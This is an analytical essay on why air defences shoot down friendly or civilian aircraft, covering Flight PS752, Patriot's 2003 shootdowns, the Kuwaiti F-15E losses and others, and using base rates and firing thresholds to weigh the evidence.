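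The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles, has a range of 12 to 16 kilometres and needs a crew of three or four. Its operator has to align the direction system with north, or the screen will show every contact on the wrong bearing. According to Iran, he misaligned it after the crew moved the vehicle, leaving the display off by 107 degrees (105 in the final report). The airliner was to the southeast, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but appeared on the screen at 250 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore looked like one approaching from the direction of Iraq.

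Iran's figures are roughly consistent with each other. Adding 107 degrees to the true bearing gives exactly 250, and adding it to the aircraft's true course of 309 degrees gives 56, close to the 52 that Iran reports the screen showed. But all of these figures come from Iran, so they don't independently confirm its account. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), the misalignment is a plausible explanation, but Iran had provided no evidence for it.

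A rotated display gives a false origin but the correct distance, speed and altitude. The airliner really was flying roughly towards the unit. The error therefore spoiled only one cue, although it was one of the best. Suppose the operator initially thought that one contact in five was an attacker, that attackers were ten times as likely as airliners to come from the southwest, and that airliners were ten times as likely as attackers to come from the airport. He would have put the chance of an attack at about 2% with a correct display and 71% with the rotated one.

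A climb is five times as likely from an airliner, so if he had then noticed that the contact was climbing, his estimate would have fallen to 33%. This supports the Canadian team's view that the misalignment should not have been enough by itself to cause the shooting. But the team says it doesn't know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude, or whether the operator could judge the aircraft's size from its radar echo.

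The operator may have lacked other cues. Air traffic controllers received Flight 752's transponder signals normally, but Russian military IFF sets can use a different frequency band from civil transponders. If this Tor's did, no airliner would have answered its challenge, so the lack of a reply wouldn't have distinguished an airliner from an enemy aircraft. Some Tors also have a camera, but it was still dark. The airliner's flashing lights might have been visible, though the Canadian team's experts thought that background light near the horizon could have made them hard to pick out. Iran hasn't explained which of these aids the unit had or whether the operator used them.

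### Forty-three seconds and an unanswered call

The times below come from Iran, mostly from its final report. The Canadian team found no reason to doubt the times for the flight and the missiles, but it did doubt the first and third rows.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the Tor 100 metres |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 receives permission to start its engines, after a military centre has approved it |
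| 06:07 | The operator switches the Tor from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report the contact to a coordination centre, but the message doesn't get through |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

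Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, told reporters that the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's own timeline, the operator had 43 seconds between detecting the aircraft and firing, and he waited 20 of those after trying to call. That is still very little time for someone who thinks a cruise missile is coming, but it is enough to check whether a contact is climbing if the display shows altitude clearly.

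He took another 30 seconds before firing the second missile, a sequence known as "shoot-look-shoot", but checking whether a target is still flying does not help identify it. According to the Canadian team's experts, he could probably also have saved the aircraft from either missile by cutting off the missile's radar guidance before it arrived.

Under Iran's procedures, an operator who couldn't reach the coordination centre and had received no order was not allowed to fire. The operator apparently heard nothing and assumed that the decision was his, and evidently nothing in the Tor itself stopped him from launching. The Canadian team thinks it very unlikely that he had authority to fire by himself, although commanders had probably delegated authority further down than usual that night.

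The Canadian team couldn't confirm that he made the call, and if he did, it is also unclear why it failed. Hajizadeh mentioned jamming as a possible cause, but Tehran's military prosecutor said nobody had found solid evidence for it. The Canadians think an overloaded network or an overworked command post is more likely. If they are right, the safeguard was weakest on the kind of night it was meant for, because a high alert produces more doubtful contacts and more messages about them.

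The operator also had reasons to expect an attack. Hajizadeh said that the air defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times, and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". No American missiles came that night. An operator who believed those warnings would have started out greatly overestimating the share of contacts that were hostile. A Tor crew is also among the first targets an attacker is likely to choose, so he may have feared for his own life.

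### Where Iran and Canada differ

The two governments agree on more than their tone suggests. The Canadian team found no evidence that anyone planned to shoot down an airliner, and nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission. It thinks he probably mistook the aircraft for a threat.

| | Iran | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| How the misalignment arose | A mistake after the 100-metre move at 04:54 | A misalignment is likely, but such a short move wouldn't normally require a new alignment |
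| Whether the Tor was operating before 06:07 | No, it was on standby | Probably yes, for about six hours |
| Whether others could have noticed | Not considered | Yes, because earlier departures would have appeared on the wrong bearing too |
| Main cause | A chain of errors by the operator | The operator's errors, and failures by his immediate command and by the officials who planned that night |

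The disagreement about whether the radar was on standby matters most, because four airliners took off between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the radar was on and misaligned, all four probably looked like aircraft coming from Iraq, yet the operator didn't fire at them. In that case, the false origin and the high alert weren't enough to make him shoot, and something else must have differed for Flight 752. The failed call is an obvious candidate. Perhaps the centre had identified the earlier flights for him, but then somebody there should have noticed that he kept reporting airliners in the wrong part of the sky.

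If the radar was off until 06:07, Flight 752 was the first departure the operator could have seen on the misaligned screen, and nobody had much chance to find the fault before he fired. This would make the misalignment look much more dangerous and his commanders somewhat less careless.

The Canadian team finds the standby claim hard to believe because Iran's air defences were on their highest alert. But a commander might keep some radars off even on a dangerous night, since a transmitting radar gives away its position and attackers tend to target these batteries first. The team's stronger objection is that Iran offered no proof. The unit's recorded data could settle the question, but Iran hadn't given outside investigators access to it.

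The Canadian conclusion that the operator and his command "very likely" had several earlier exchanges is also an inference. It assumes that the radar was on and that he followed the procedure Iran described. The team had classified information that may support the conclusion, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

### Why airliners were still flying

Iran's military had rated the risk of its forces misidentifying an aircraft leaving Tehran as "low". It rated the risk as high on four air routes in western Iran, and very high for flights crossing the border with Iraq, because controllers might have too little time to divert aircraft if the Americans attacked. Controllers began to clear those four routes at about 05:15, three hours after the missile launch. The Canadian team points out that the same concern about time applied to Tehran.

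The US Federal Aviation Administration had less information but was more worried. At 03:40 it banned American airlines from the Tehran region, citing the danger of "miscalculation or misidentification". The notice didn't go to Ukraine. Iran issued no warning before Flight 752 left, and eight other airliners had taken off from the same airport since the attack on Iraq.

The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was military approval before departure, which Iran introduced at about 04:00 so that its air defences would know which aircraft were civil. A military centre approved the flight 19 minutes before the Tor fired. Nobody outside Iran knows whether word of the approval reached the operator or the officers directly above him. Even if it did, the misalignment could have made it misleading, because an operator told to expect an airliner to the southeast would have seen nothing there and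 an unexplained contact to the southwest.

Iran's investigators describe four failures: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the shot without permission. They argue that the airliner would have been safe if any one of them had been absent. A planner who reasons this way can easily underestimate the risk, because a high alert can weaken all four safeguards at once by tiring crews, loading the network and making everyone expect an attack. To illustrate with invented rates, if each safeguard fails one time in 50 on an ordinary night, and the failures are independent, all four fail once in 6.25 million flights. If each fails one time in five on a night of high alert, all four fail once in 625 flights, which means a 1.6% chance of a disaster over ten departures.

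According to the Canadian team, Iran's military later repeated its assessment with the actual errors included and still concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly. It is hard to see what evidence could have led the military to a different conclusion.

Unlike moving the threshold, closing the airspace would have reduced both kinds of error. There would have been no airliners to shoot down, and an operator could have fired at an unknown contact with more confidence that it was hostile. A closure does strand passengers and cost money, and closing the airspace before the attack on Iraq might have revealed the plan. After two o'clock that morning, Iran no longer needed to keep the attack secret.

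### The drone that may have passed for a friend

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. The next day, two anonymous officials gave the Associated Press a preliminary explanation (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). The officials said the attacking drone had flown in low while an American drone was returning to the base. The defenders may have confused the two, and nobody tried to shoot the attacker down.

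The Washington Post soon reported a different early assessment, that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect it. Neither account comes from a completed investigation, and they describe different failures. Better identification or a lower threshold for firing might help a crew that mistakes an attacker for a friend, but neither would help a crew that never detects the attacker.

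Both accounts could be partly right, since a crew that detects only one of two drones has little reason to doubt that the drone is the friendly one it expects. Suppose that 200 of a base's own drones return for every one that attacks, and that losing a friendly drone is a hundredth as bad as letting an attacker through. The crew should then fire when the chance of an attack exceeds about 1%. If one drone appears when one is due, the chance that it is an attacker is about 0.5%, and the crew is right to hold fire. If two appear when only one is due, and the crew can't explain the extra one, the chance for each is about 50%, so the crew should be willing to shoot at both.

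In this example, the number of drones is therefore better evidence than anything the crew can measure about either drone. But the crew can use that number only if it knows how many friendly drones to expect and its radar detects all of them.

If the officials' explanation is right, the mistake at Tower 22 in Jordan also came from expectation, because the soldiers were expecting a friendly drone and mistook the attacking one for it. The Tor operator, who expected an attack, apparently made the opposite error and took an airliner for a missile.

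### Airliners taken for drones

Firing at a harmless drone usually destroys only the drone, so a crew that expects drones has a good reason to shoot on weak evidence. But the contact may be something else. Suppose a missed attack does 50 units of harm and shooting down a harmless drone does 1. If every harmless contact is a drone, the crew should fire when the chance of an attack exceeds 2%. Now suppose one harmless contact in 50 is an airliner, and shooting that down does 1,000 units of harm. The average harm from a false engagement rises to 21, and the threshold rises to 30%. A crew that has stopped considering airliners will still use the 2% threshold when it should use 30%.

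Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 is the deadliest recent example. On 25 December 2024, the Embraer jet was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Its pilots lost satellite navigation and couldn't land at Grozny. Something then damaged the aircraft. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed near Aktau, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

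Kazakhstan's preliminary report in February 2025 described damage from metal objects that had struck the aircraft from outside. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles, fired at Ukrainian drones, had exploded a few metres from the airliner. The wreckage and Russia's admission are strong evidence that Russian air defences caused the crash, but the evidence about the decision to fire is poor. Putin's account is consistent with two explanations. If a crew took the airliner for a drone, that was a false engagement in the ordinary sense. If the crew aimed at a real drone and the missile exploded near the wrong aircraft, the crew may have identified its target correctly but overlooked other aircraft nearby.

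On 28 September 2025, soldiers at Borris, a military camp and firing range in Denmark, fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. The shooting followed days of unexplained drone sightings at Danish and Norwegian installations. It isn't clear what the target was. Denmark's Defence Command says the soldiers fired at 8:20 p.m., about ten minutes after an airliner had passed. The chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, denied that anyone had fired at a manned aircraft.

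The Danish broadcaster TV2 has found evidence against this timing. According to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026), radar data show a Widerøe Dash 8 crossing the camp at 2,800 metres between 8:06 and 8:07, on its way to Billund airport. At 8:09 a local resident, Helge Madsen, sent a message saying "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". He and his wife say they saw an object with flashing lights pass over just before they heard the shots. Another witness called the police at 8:15 to report gunfire and a suspected drone.

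The message and the phone call are much better evidence than memories, because they were made before anybody knew the exact time would matter. If their times are right, somebody was shooting before 8:15. This doesn't quite prove that the soldiers fired at the airliner. Borris is a firing range, so gunfire there is not unusual, and there could have been two bursts that evening. But the military now has to explain the earlier shots. In July 2026 the police were still investigating, and the defence minister had asked the Defence Command to review TV2's findings.

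The mistake would be easy to make at night. A Dash 8 has a wingspan of about 28 metres, and from 2,800 metres below it looks as wide as a half-metre drone at a height of 50 metres. If the airliner is flying at 140 metres a second, it crosses the sky at the same apparent speed as that drone would at 2.5 metres a second, about the pace of a slow jog. An observer who doesn't know the distance can't work out the size or the speed, and a few lights in the dark give little idea of distance. The lights should have made the soldiers more cautious, since an airliner has to show them and a spy has good reason not to. But hobby drones carry lights too, and the soldiers might have been worried about some of those.

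Public concern about drones can also reinforce itself. People who are looking for drones report more lights in the sky, and a guard who hears of ten sightings may count each one as evidence that drones are common. If most of them were airliners or stars, his estimate of the base rate has risen without any increase in real drones.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six aviators ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that Kuwaiti air defences had fired on the jets by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

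The evidence for this much is good, because it comes from the victims' own command, which had no obvious reason to blame an ally falsely. The details are less certain. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal's sources, citing an initial report, said a single F/A-18 had shot down all three. In *Iran conflict 2026*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Binnie (2026) describes that claim as uncorroborated. Central Command would not comment on the Kuwaiti jet's suspected role while the investigation continued.

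A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he found the incident perplexing. A pilot on an air defence mission should first challenge the other aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes back, go and look at it. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and flying without a transponder signal is not a hostile act. Because all six aviators survived, the former pilot also inferred that small heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. If he is right, the attacker may have been close enough to see what he was shooting at. It isn't clear whether the F-15Es' IFF was on.

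Iran offered its own explanation on 17 June, when state television showed three men, their faces hidden, who said they had flown two old F-5 fighters to Kuwait below 15 metres and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so badly that one of their fighters shot down the American jets. Central Command's mention of Iranian aircraft makes some kind of raid more believable. But men flying home in radio silence could not have known why a Kuwaiti pilot fired, so their statement is poor evidence about the cause. They and their government also had an obvious interest in taking credit.

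The Kuwaitis had other reasons to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before, and Kuwait's defence ministry reported engaging hostile targets around dawn. As with the *Stark* and the *Vincennes*, a false engagement followed a missed attack, but nobody has shown that the missed attack influenced the person who later fired.

If one pilot did shoot down all three jets, we shouldn't count the losses as three separate misjudgements, because one wrong identification can lead to all three. After deciding that one aircraft in the group was hostile, he could easily have applied the same label to the others, as operators may do under the American rule of "guilt by association".

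### Comparing the cases

| Case | Quality of evidence | What the defenders expected | Harmless traffic | Communications | Authority to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752 | Good on the sequence, disputed on the causes | An American counterattack | Airliners, in normal numbers | Call to headquarters failed, according to Iran | Held by headquarters |
| Tower 22 | Weak, from early and anonymous accounts | A returning American drone, according to officials | Friendly drones | No failure reported | Not public |
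| Flight 8243 | Strong on what caused the damage, poor on the decision | Ukrainian drones | At least one airliner | Pilots lost satellite navigation | Not public |
| Borris | Fairly good on the time of the shots, unsettled on the target | Unidentified drones | Airliners flying to Billund | No failure reported | Not public |
| Kuwait | Good on who fired, weak on how and why | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | American jets | Unclear whether IFF was on | Not public |

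In every case the defenders seem to have seen roughly what they expected. We would find this if expectations shaped how people read ambiguous contacts, but we would also find it if they had no effect, because forces that expect an attack are the ones that are armed, alert and likely to shoot. The earlier departures from Tehran would be a useful comparison if Iran showed whether the Tor's radar was on.

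Mixed traffic is a more likely common cause than lack of time. In all five cases, something harmless was flying, or due to fly, where the defenders were looking for an enemy, and they apparently had no reliable way to tell the two apart. Lack of time explains less than officials sometimes suggest. Only Flight 752 has a published timeline of the decision, and the operator had four times as long as his commander claimed. The soldiers at Borris had no known reason to think the object was about to attack them, so they could probably have waited and watched it.

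Tehran is the only case in which lost communications clearly mattered, and even there the rule was to hold fire when contact was lost. Who held authority to fire is harder to compare, because only Iran has described its arrangements. The Iranian case shows that keeping authority at headquarters gives little protection if the operator can launch without approval.

No public account of these five cases describes a machine labelling a harmless aircraft as hostile, as the Patriot missile system did with allied jets in 2003. In systems like the Tor, software typically picks out radar echoes that meet set criteria and displays them as targets of unknown identity. According to Iran, the operator decided that Flight 752 was a threat. At Borris, soldiers apparently judged by eye. Russia and Kuwait have not explained how their forces identified the aircraft they hit, so automated classification may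 have contributed to those errors. An automatic classifier in the Tor would have received the same false bearing as the operator, but it might still have labelled Flight 752 correctly if it had given enough weight to the plane's steady climb at an airliner's speed.

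## What deployed systems show over many engagements

Some of the best public figures on how often an air defence system makes mistakes come from Iraq in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two allied jets.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile struck it at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

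The crew had few ways to check the machine's label, and each of them let the crew down.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado didn't reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit didn't show |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1), which all coalition aircraft used | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
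| Asking battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| Waiting to see where the contact went | The crew fired first. The system would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed |

The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it looked, because Patriot's software had already used it, along with the flight path, to classify the track as a missile. If the crew took the missing reply as confirmation of that classification, they counted the same evidence twice.

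The flight path was weak evidence too. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. If the intelligence about Iraq was right, narrower criteria, unlike a higher threshold, would have prevented some false alarms without letting any more Iraqi missiles through.

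After the shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system could fire. This precaution failed on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

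By this account, Patriot wrongly classified interference as a ballistic missile, and the interceptor then homed in on the jet. Official summaries instead say that the system classified the jet itself as a missile. If the account is right, a perfect IFF reply might not have saved the pilot, because the crew were not looking at a track of his aircraft.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation a clear case of hindsight bias. The standby order had also left the system's default of firing unchanged, with only a single switch blocking it, so an order that sounded like preparation was the last step before firing.

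It is less clear how the crew came to fire at the Tornado. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 Georgetown University study, states that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot at a misidentified track. The Ministry of Defence's statement that the crew launched the missile fits semi-automatic mode better, though a crew in automatic mode would also have had a minute to intervene. If a person did approve the shot, requiring human approval didn't protect the Tornado.

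### What the crews had learned

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic firing was reasonable there because the stakes were enormous and there was little else the system could hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army initially advised crews not to use it.

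The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view of automatic operation. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was delighted with the results. Hawley says it then assigned less experienced soldiers to the crews and trained them less. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of trouble, but it had no effect.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this. Operators who only monitor a machine struggle to stay vigilant when nothing happens for hours. They also lose track of the wider situation, so when something goes wrong they have to work out what is happening before they can decide whether to intervene.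 Army training made matters worse by emphasising rote drills. The Ministry of Defence independently found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

Hawley's account is more convincing than most explanations of accidents because he gave his warning in 1992, before anyone knew what would happen. But a warning that a complicated weapon will eventually hit the wrong target, with no date or rate attached, would be hard to prove wrong. He also doesn't compare well-trained and badly trained crews in combat, so we can't tell from his account how many false engagements better training would prevent. His account does fit the laboratory finding that people check a machine less when it is usually right.

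By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews how to question its labels. But it hadn't made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

He wants to keep the automatic mode because he thinks a crew that distrusts the machine and keeps interfering could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. His account of what followed the second shootdown shows the same concern. The Air Force, which controls Patriot's fire, took away the batteries' authority to shoot without permission, even in self-defence. Because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, this put Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the new rule would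 have done.

Other investigators gave more weight to other faults. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put poor IFF first. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article, uses the 2003 shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. These explanations are compatible, and two shootdowns are too few to show which fault mattered most.

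### How often was Patriot wrong?

The Defense Science Board also published the figures needed to estimate an error rate. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). There were up to 62 Patriot fire units, 40 of them American. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The two false engagements give very different error rates depending on which of these figures we divide by.

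| What the rate measures | Calculation | False engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Share of friendly sorties | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Share of possible meetings between a sortie and a fire unit | 2 of about 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

All three figures are correct. Hawley cites the first, which makes Patriot look unsafe, while a manufacturer would probably prefer the last. Someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot launch needs the first, and a pilot who wants to know how dangerous a flight is needs something like the second.

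The middle figure is still a poor guide for that pilot. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 170,000 (a 95% confidence interval, assuming that the two were independent). The denominator also leaves out several things that matter:

- It doesn't separate sorties that flew within Patriot's reach from those that never did.
- It includes flights made after 2 April, when the batteries could no longer fire on their own authority. If the sorties were spread evenly over the 30 days, only about 19,000 came before that, and the rate doubles to about 1 in 10,000.
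- It mixes aircraft with working IFF and aircraft without. If one sortie in a hundred had a hidden IFF fault like the Tornado's, there were 410 such flights, and one of them ended in a shootdown.
- It has no place for false tracks like the one that led to the F/A-18's loss. We would need to know how many missiles the system imagined, and how often crews ignored them.

The record against attackers also depends on which attacks are counted. The score of nine out of nine covers only ballistic missiles aimed at areas that Patriot was defending. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), an article on a report by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, points out that Patriot couldn't handle Iraqi cruise missiles, two of which got past by flying low. Counting those two makes the score nine out of eleven, though including them is debatable because Patriot's assigned task in that war was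 to stop ballistic missiles.

Even on the favourable figures, almost one engagement in five was false, mainly because there were about 4,500 friendly aircraft sorties for each missile. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had kept the same rates, it would have engaged 1,000 missiles and two friendly jets, and 99.8% of its engagements would have been right. The Defense Science Board similarly described Patriot's largely automatic operation as designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to that war. It recommended giving operators more control.

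### How Aegis and Patriot divide the work

The Navy's Aegis system can also fire by itself. CSET's study compares the settings of the two systems.

| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person labels each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The machine labels tracks | Identification doctrine, with separate doctrines for sending IFF challenges and for removing false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
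| The machine picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine (SM stands for Standard Missile) | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| The machine fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

In Aegis, a *doctrine* or *doctrine statement* is a rule that the crew activates to set how the computer handles tracks that meet certain conditions. A crew could, for example, let the ship fire by itself only at fast, low contacts heading straight for it, and leave every other decision to a person. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence a decision. Patriot did allow some selectivity, since batteries in 2003 could be in automatic mode against ballistic missiles in particular. Narrow rules prevent only some mistakes, because a false track that happens to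 have a missile's speed and course will satisfy them.

The labels for these modes can mislead. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, as describing "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although a person who can only override the system is on the loop.

The two services also used their systems differently. CSET cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred to have several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, even when the system could do it for them. But human judgement isn't always more cautious. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment may well be faulty, and recommended sending aircraft to look at any contact that didn't reply. It told sailors to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. A sailor who followed that advice would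 have classified the Tornado as an enemy because it didn't reply, as Patriot's software did.

CSET concludes that either approach can lead to disaster. It uses the *Vincennes* as its example of failure under the Navy's approach, though it repeats the mistaken claim that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. The *Gettysburg*'s shootdown later in 2024 would be another example. None of this shows which approach is safer, because Aegis and Patriot do different jobs in different traffic, and nobody has published how many contacts either has classified correctly.

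### When firing by default makes sense

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, mostly does not rely on identifying its targets. An unguided rocket follows a predictable arc once its motor burns out, so a computer can use radar tracking of the first part to estimate where it will land. If that is open ground or the sea, the system holds fire. Even when the rocket is known to be hostile, letting it land is the right decision because an interceptor would be wasted on it.

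The firing rule therefore compares the expected harm with the value of the interceptor. Suppose a rocket that hits a populated area does 100 units of harm, and an interceptor is worth 1 unit and works 90% of the time. Firing is worthwhile when the chance of such a hit exceeds 1/(0.9 × 100), or about 1.1%. If interceptors are running out and each is worth 10 units, the threshold rises to about 11%, so the commander has to accept more risk to people on the ground.

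This policy makes success rates hard to interpret. If an enemy fired 1,000 rockets and Iron Dome let 700 go, engaged 300 and destroyed 270, it would have stopped 90% of the rockets it engaged but only 27% of those fired. If seven of the 700 then hit houses because the predictions were wrong, they would count as missed attacks but wouldn't affect the 90%. Iron Dome would have stopped 88% of the 307 dangerous rockets.

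Iron Dome can also make false engagements. In March 2018 it launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza that its sensors had misidentified as rockets. The mistake was expensive but hurt nobody, which is one reason such a highly automated defence is easier to accept against rockets than against aircraft.

Phalanx is a radar-controlled gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis and Patriot among systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. In automatic mode, it fires at contacts whose speed and course look threatening, unless somebody stops it. The gun is effective only to about 1,500 metres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds, so requiring approval at that point would in effect disable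 it. The crew has to decide earlier, when choosing whether to put the gun in automatic mode, and the *Stark*'s Phalanx was on standby when the missiles arrived.

Short range makes this default less dangerous. Few harmless aircraft fly fast and straight at a warship from a kilometre and a half away, so a contact doing that is much more likely to be a missile than one at 40 kilometres. But Phalanx has hit friendly ships and aircraft. In February 1991 the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at chaff that the battleship *Missouri* had just launched, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target, though both aviators survived.

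### Counts from recent wars

Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 are very few by recent standards. During the 40-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026, the United States and its partners intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*, which quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region. The US Army made over 1,200 of these interceptions. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, and the defenders reportedly stopped about 90% of them.

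Air traffic in 2026 was also very different from that over Iraq in 2003. Daily Alert, a news digest, quotes a statement by Cooper that mentions more than 10,200 sorties. With 7,500 interceptions, that is fewer than one and a half sorties for each attacker, compared with 4,500 sorties for each attacker in 2003. The figure probably leaves out Israeli and Gulf aircraft, and certainly airliners, but even ten times as many flights would leave the ratio far below that of 2003. A default that was dangerous over Iraq might have been sensible during the first nights of the Iranian attacks, and dangerous again a few weeks later, when few missiles were coming.

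In the known false engagements of 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three F-15Es. The Congressional Research Service (2026) includes them in a list of 42 American aircraft lost or damaged in the campaign. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) adds that the researchers worked from public sources and had no access to classified assessments. The list, including the number of aircraft lost to friendly fire, may change as more becomes known about what hit each one.

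Three losses in 10,200 sorties is 1 in 3,400, or six times the rate in Iraq in 2003, but this does not show that air defence has become more dangerous to friendly aircraft. If one Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three jets, the rate is based on a single misidentification. One event in 10,200 sorties is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000, which easily includes the 2003 figure. That pilot was also apparently flying a fighter, so his mistake is weak evidence about Patriot batteries.

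Counts from the Red Sea are harder to use. In January 2025 the US Navy said its ships had fired nearly 400 missiles and gun rounds at Houthi weapons over about 15 months, but a crew may fire several rounds at one drone, so this isn't a count of engagements. Two mistakes are publicly known, one by the *Gettysburg* and one by the German frigate *Hessen*. In February 2024 the *Hessen* fired two missiles at a drone it couldn't identify, reportedly after asking allies whether it was theirs. The drone was an American Reaper, and it survived because both missiles failed.

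Ukraine has faced far more drones and missiles than the Gulf states. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Russia has routinely launched as many as 700 in a day. Ukraine's best interception rates are similar to the 80–90% that some Gulf states claim. There is no comparable public figure for Ukraine's false engagements. When a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a Russian attack in August 2024, a member of parliament said that a Patriot had shot it down, but the air force didn't confirm it.

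### What an interception rate leaves out

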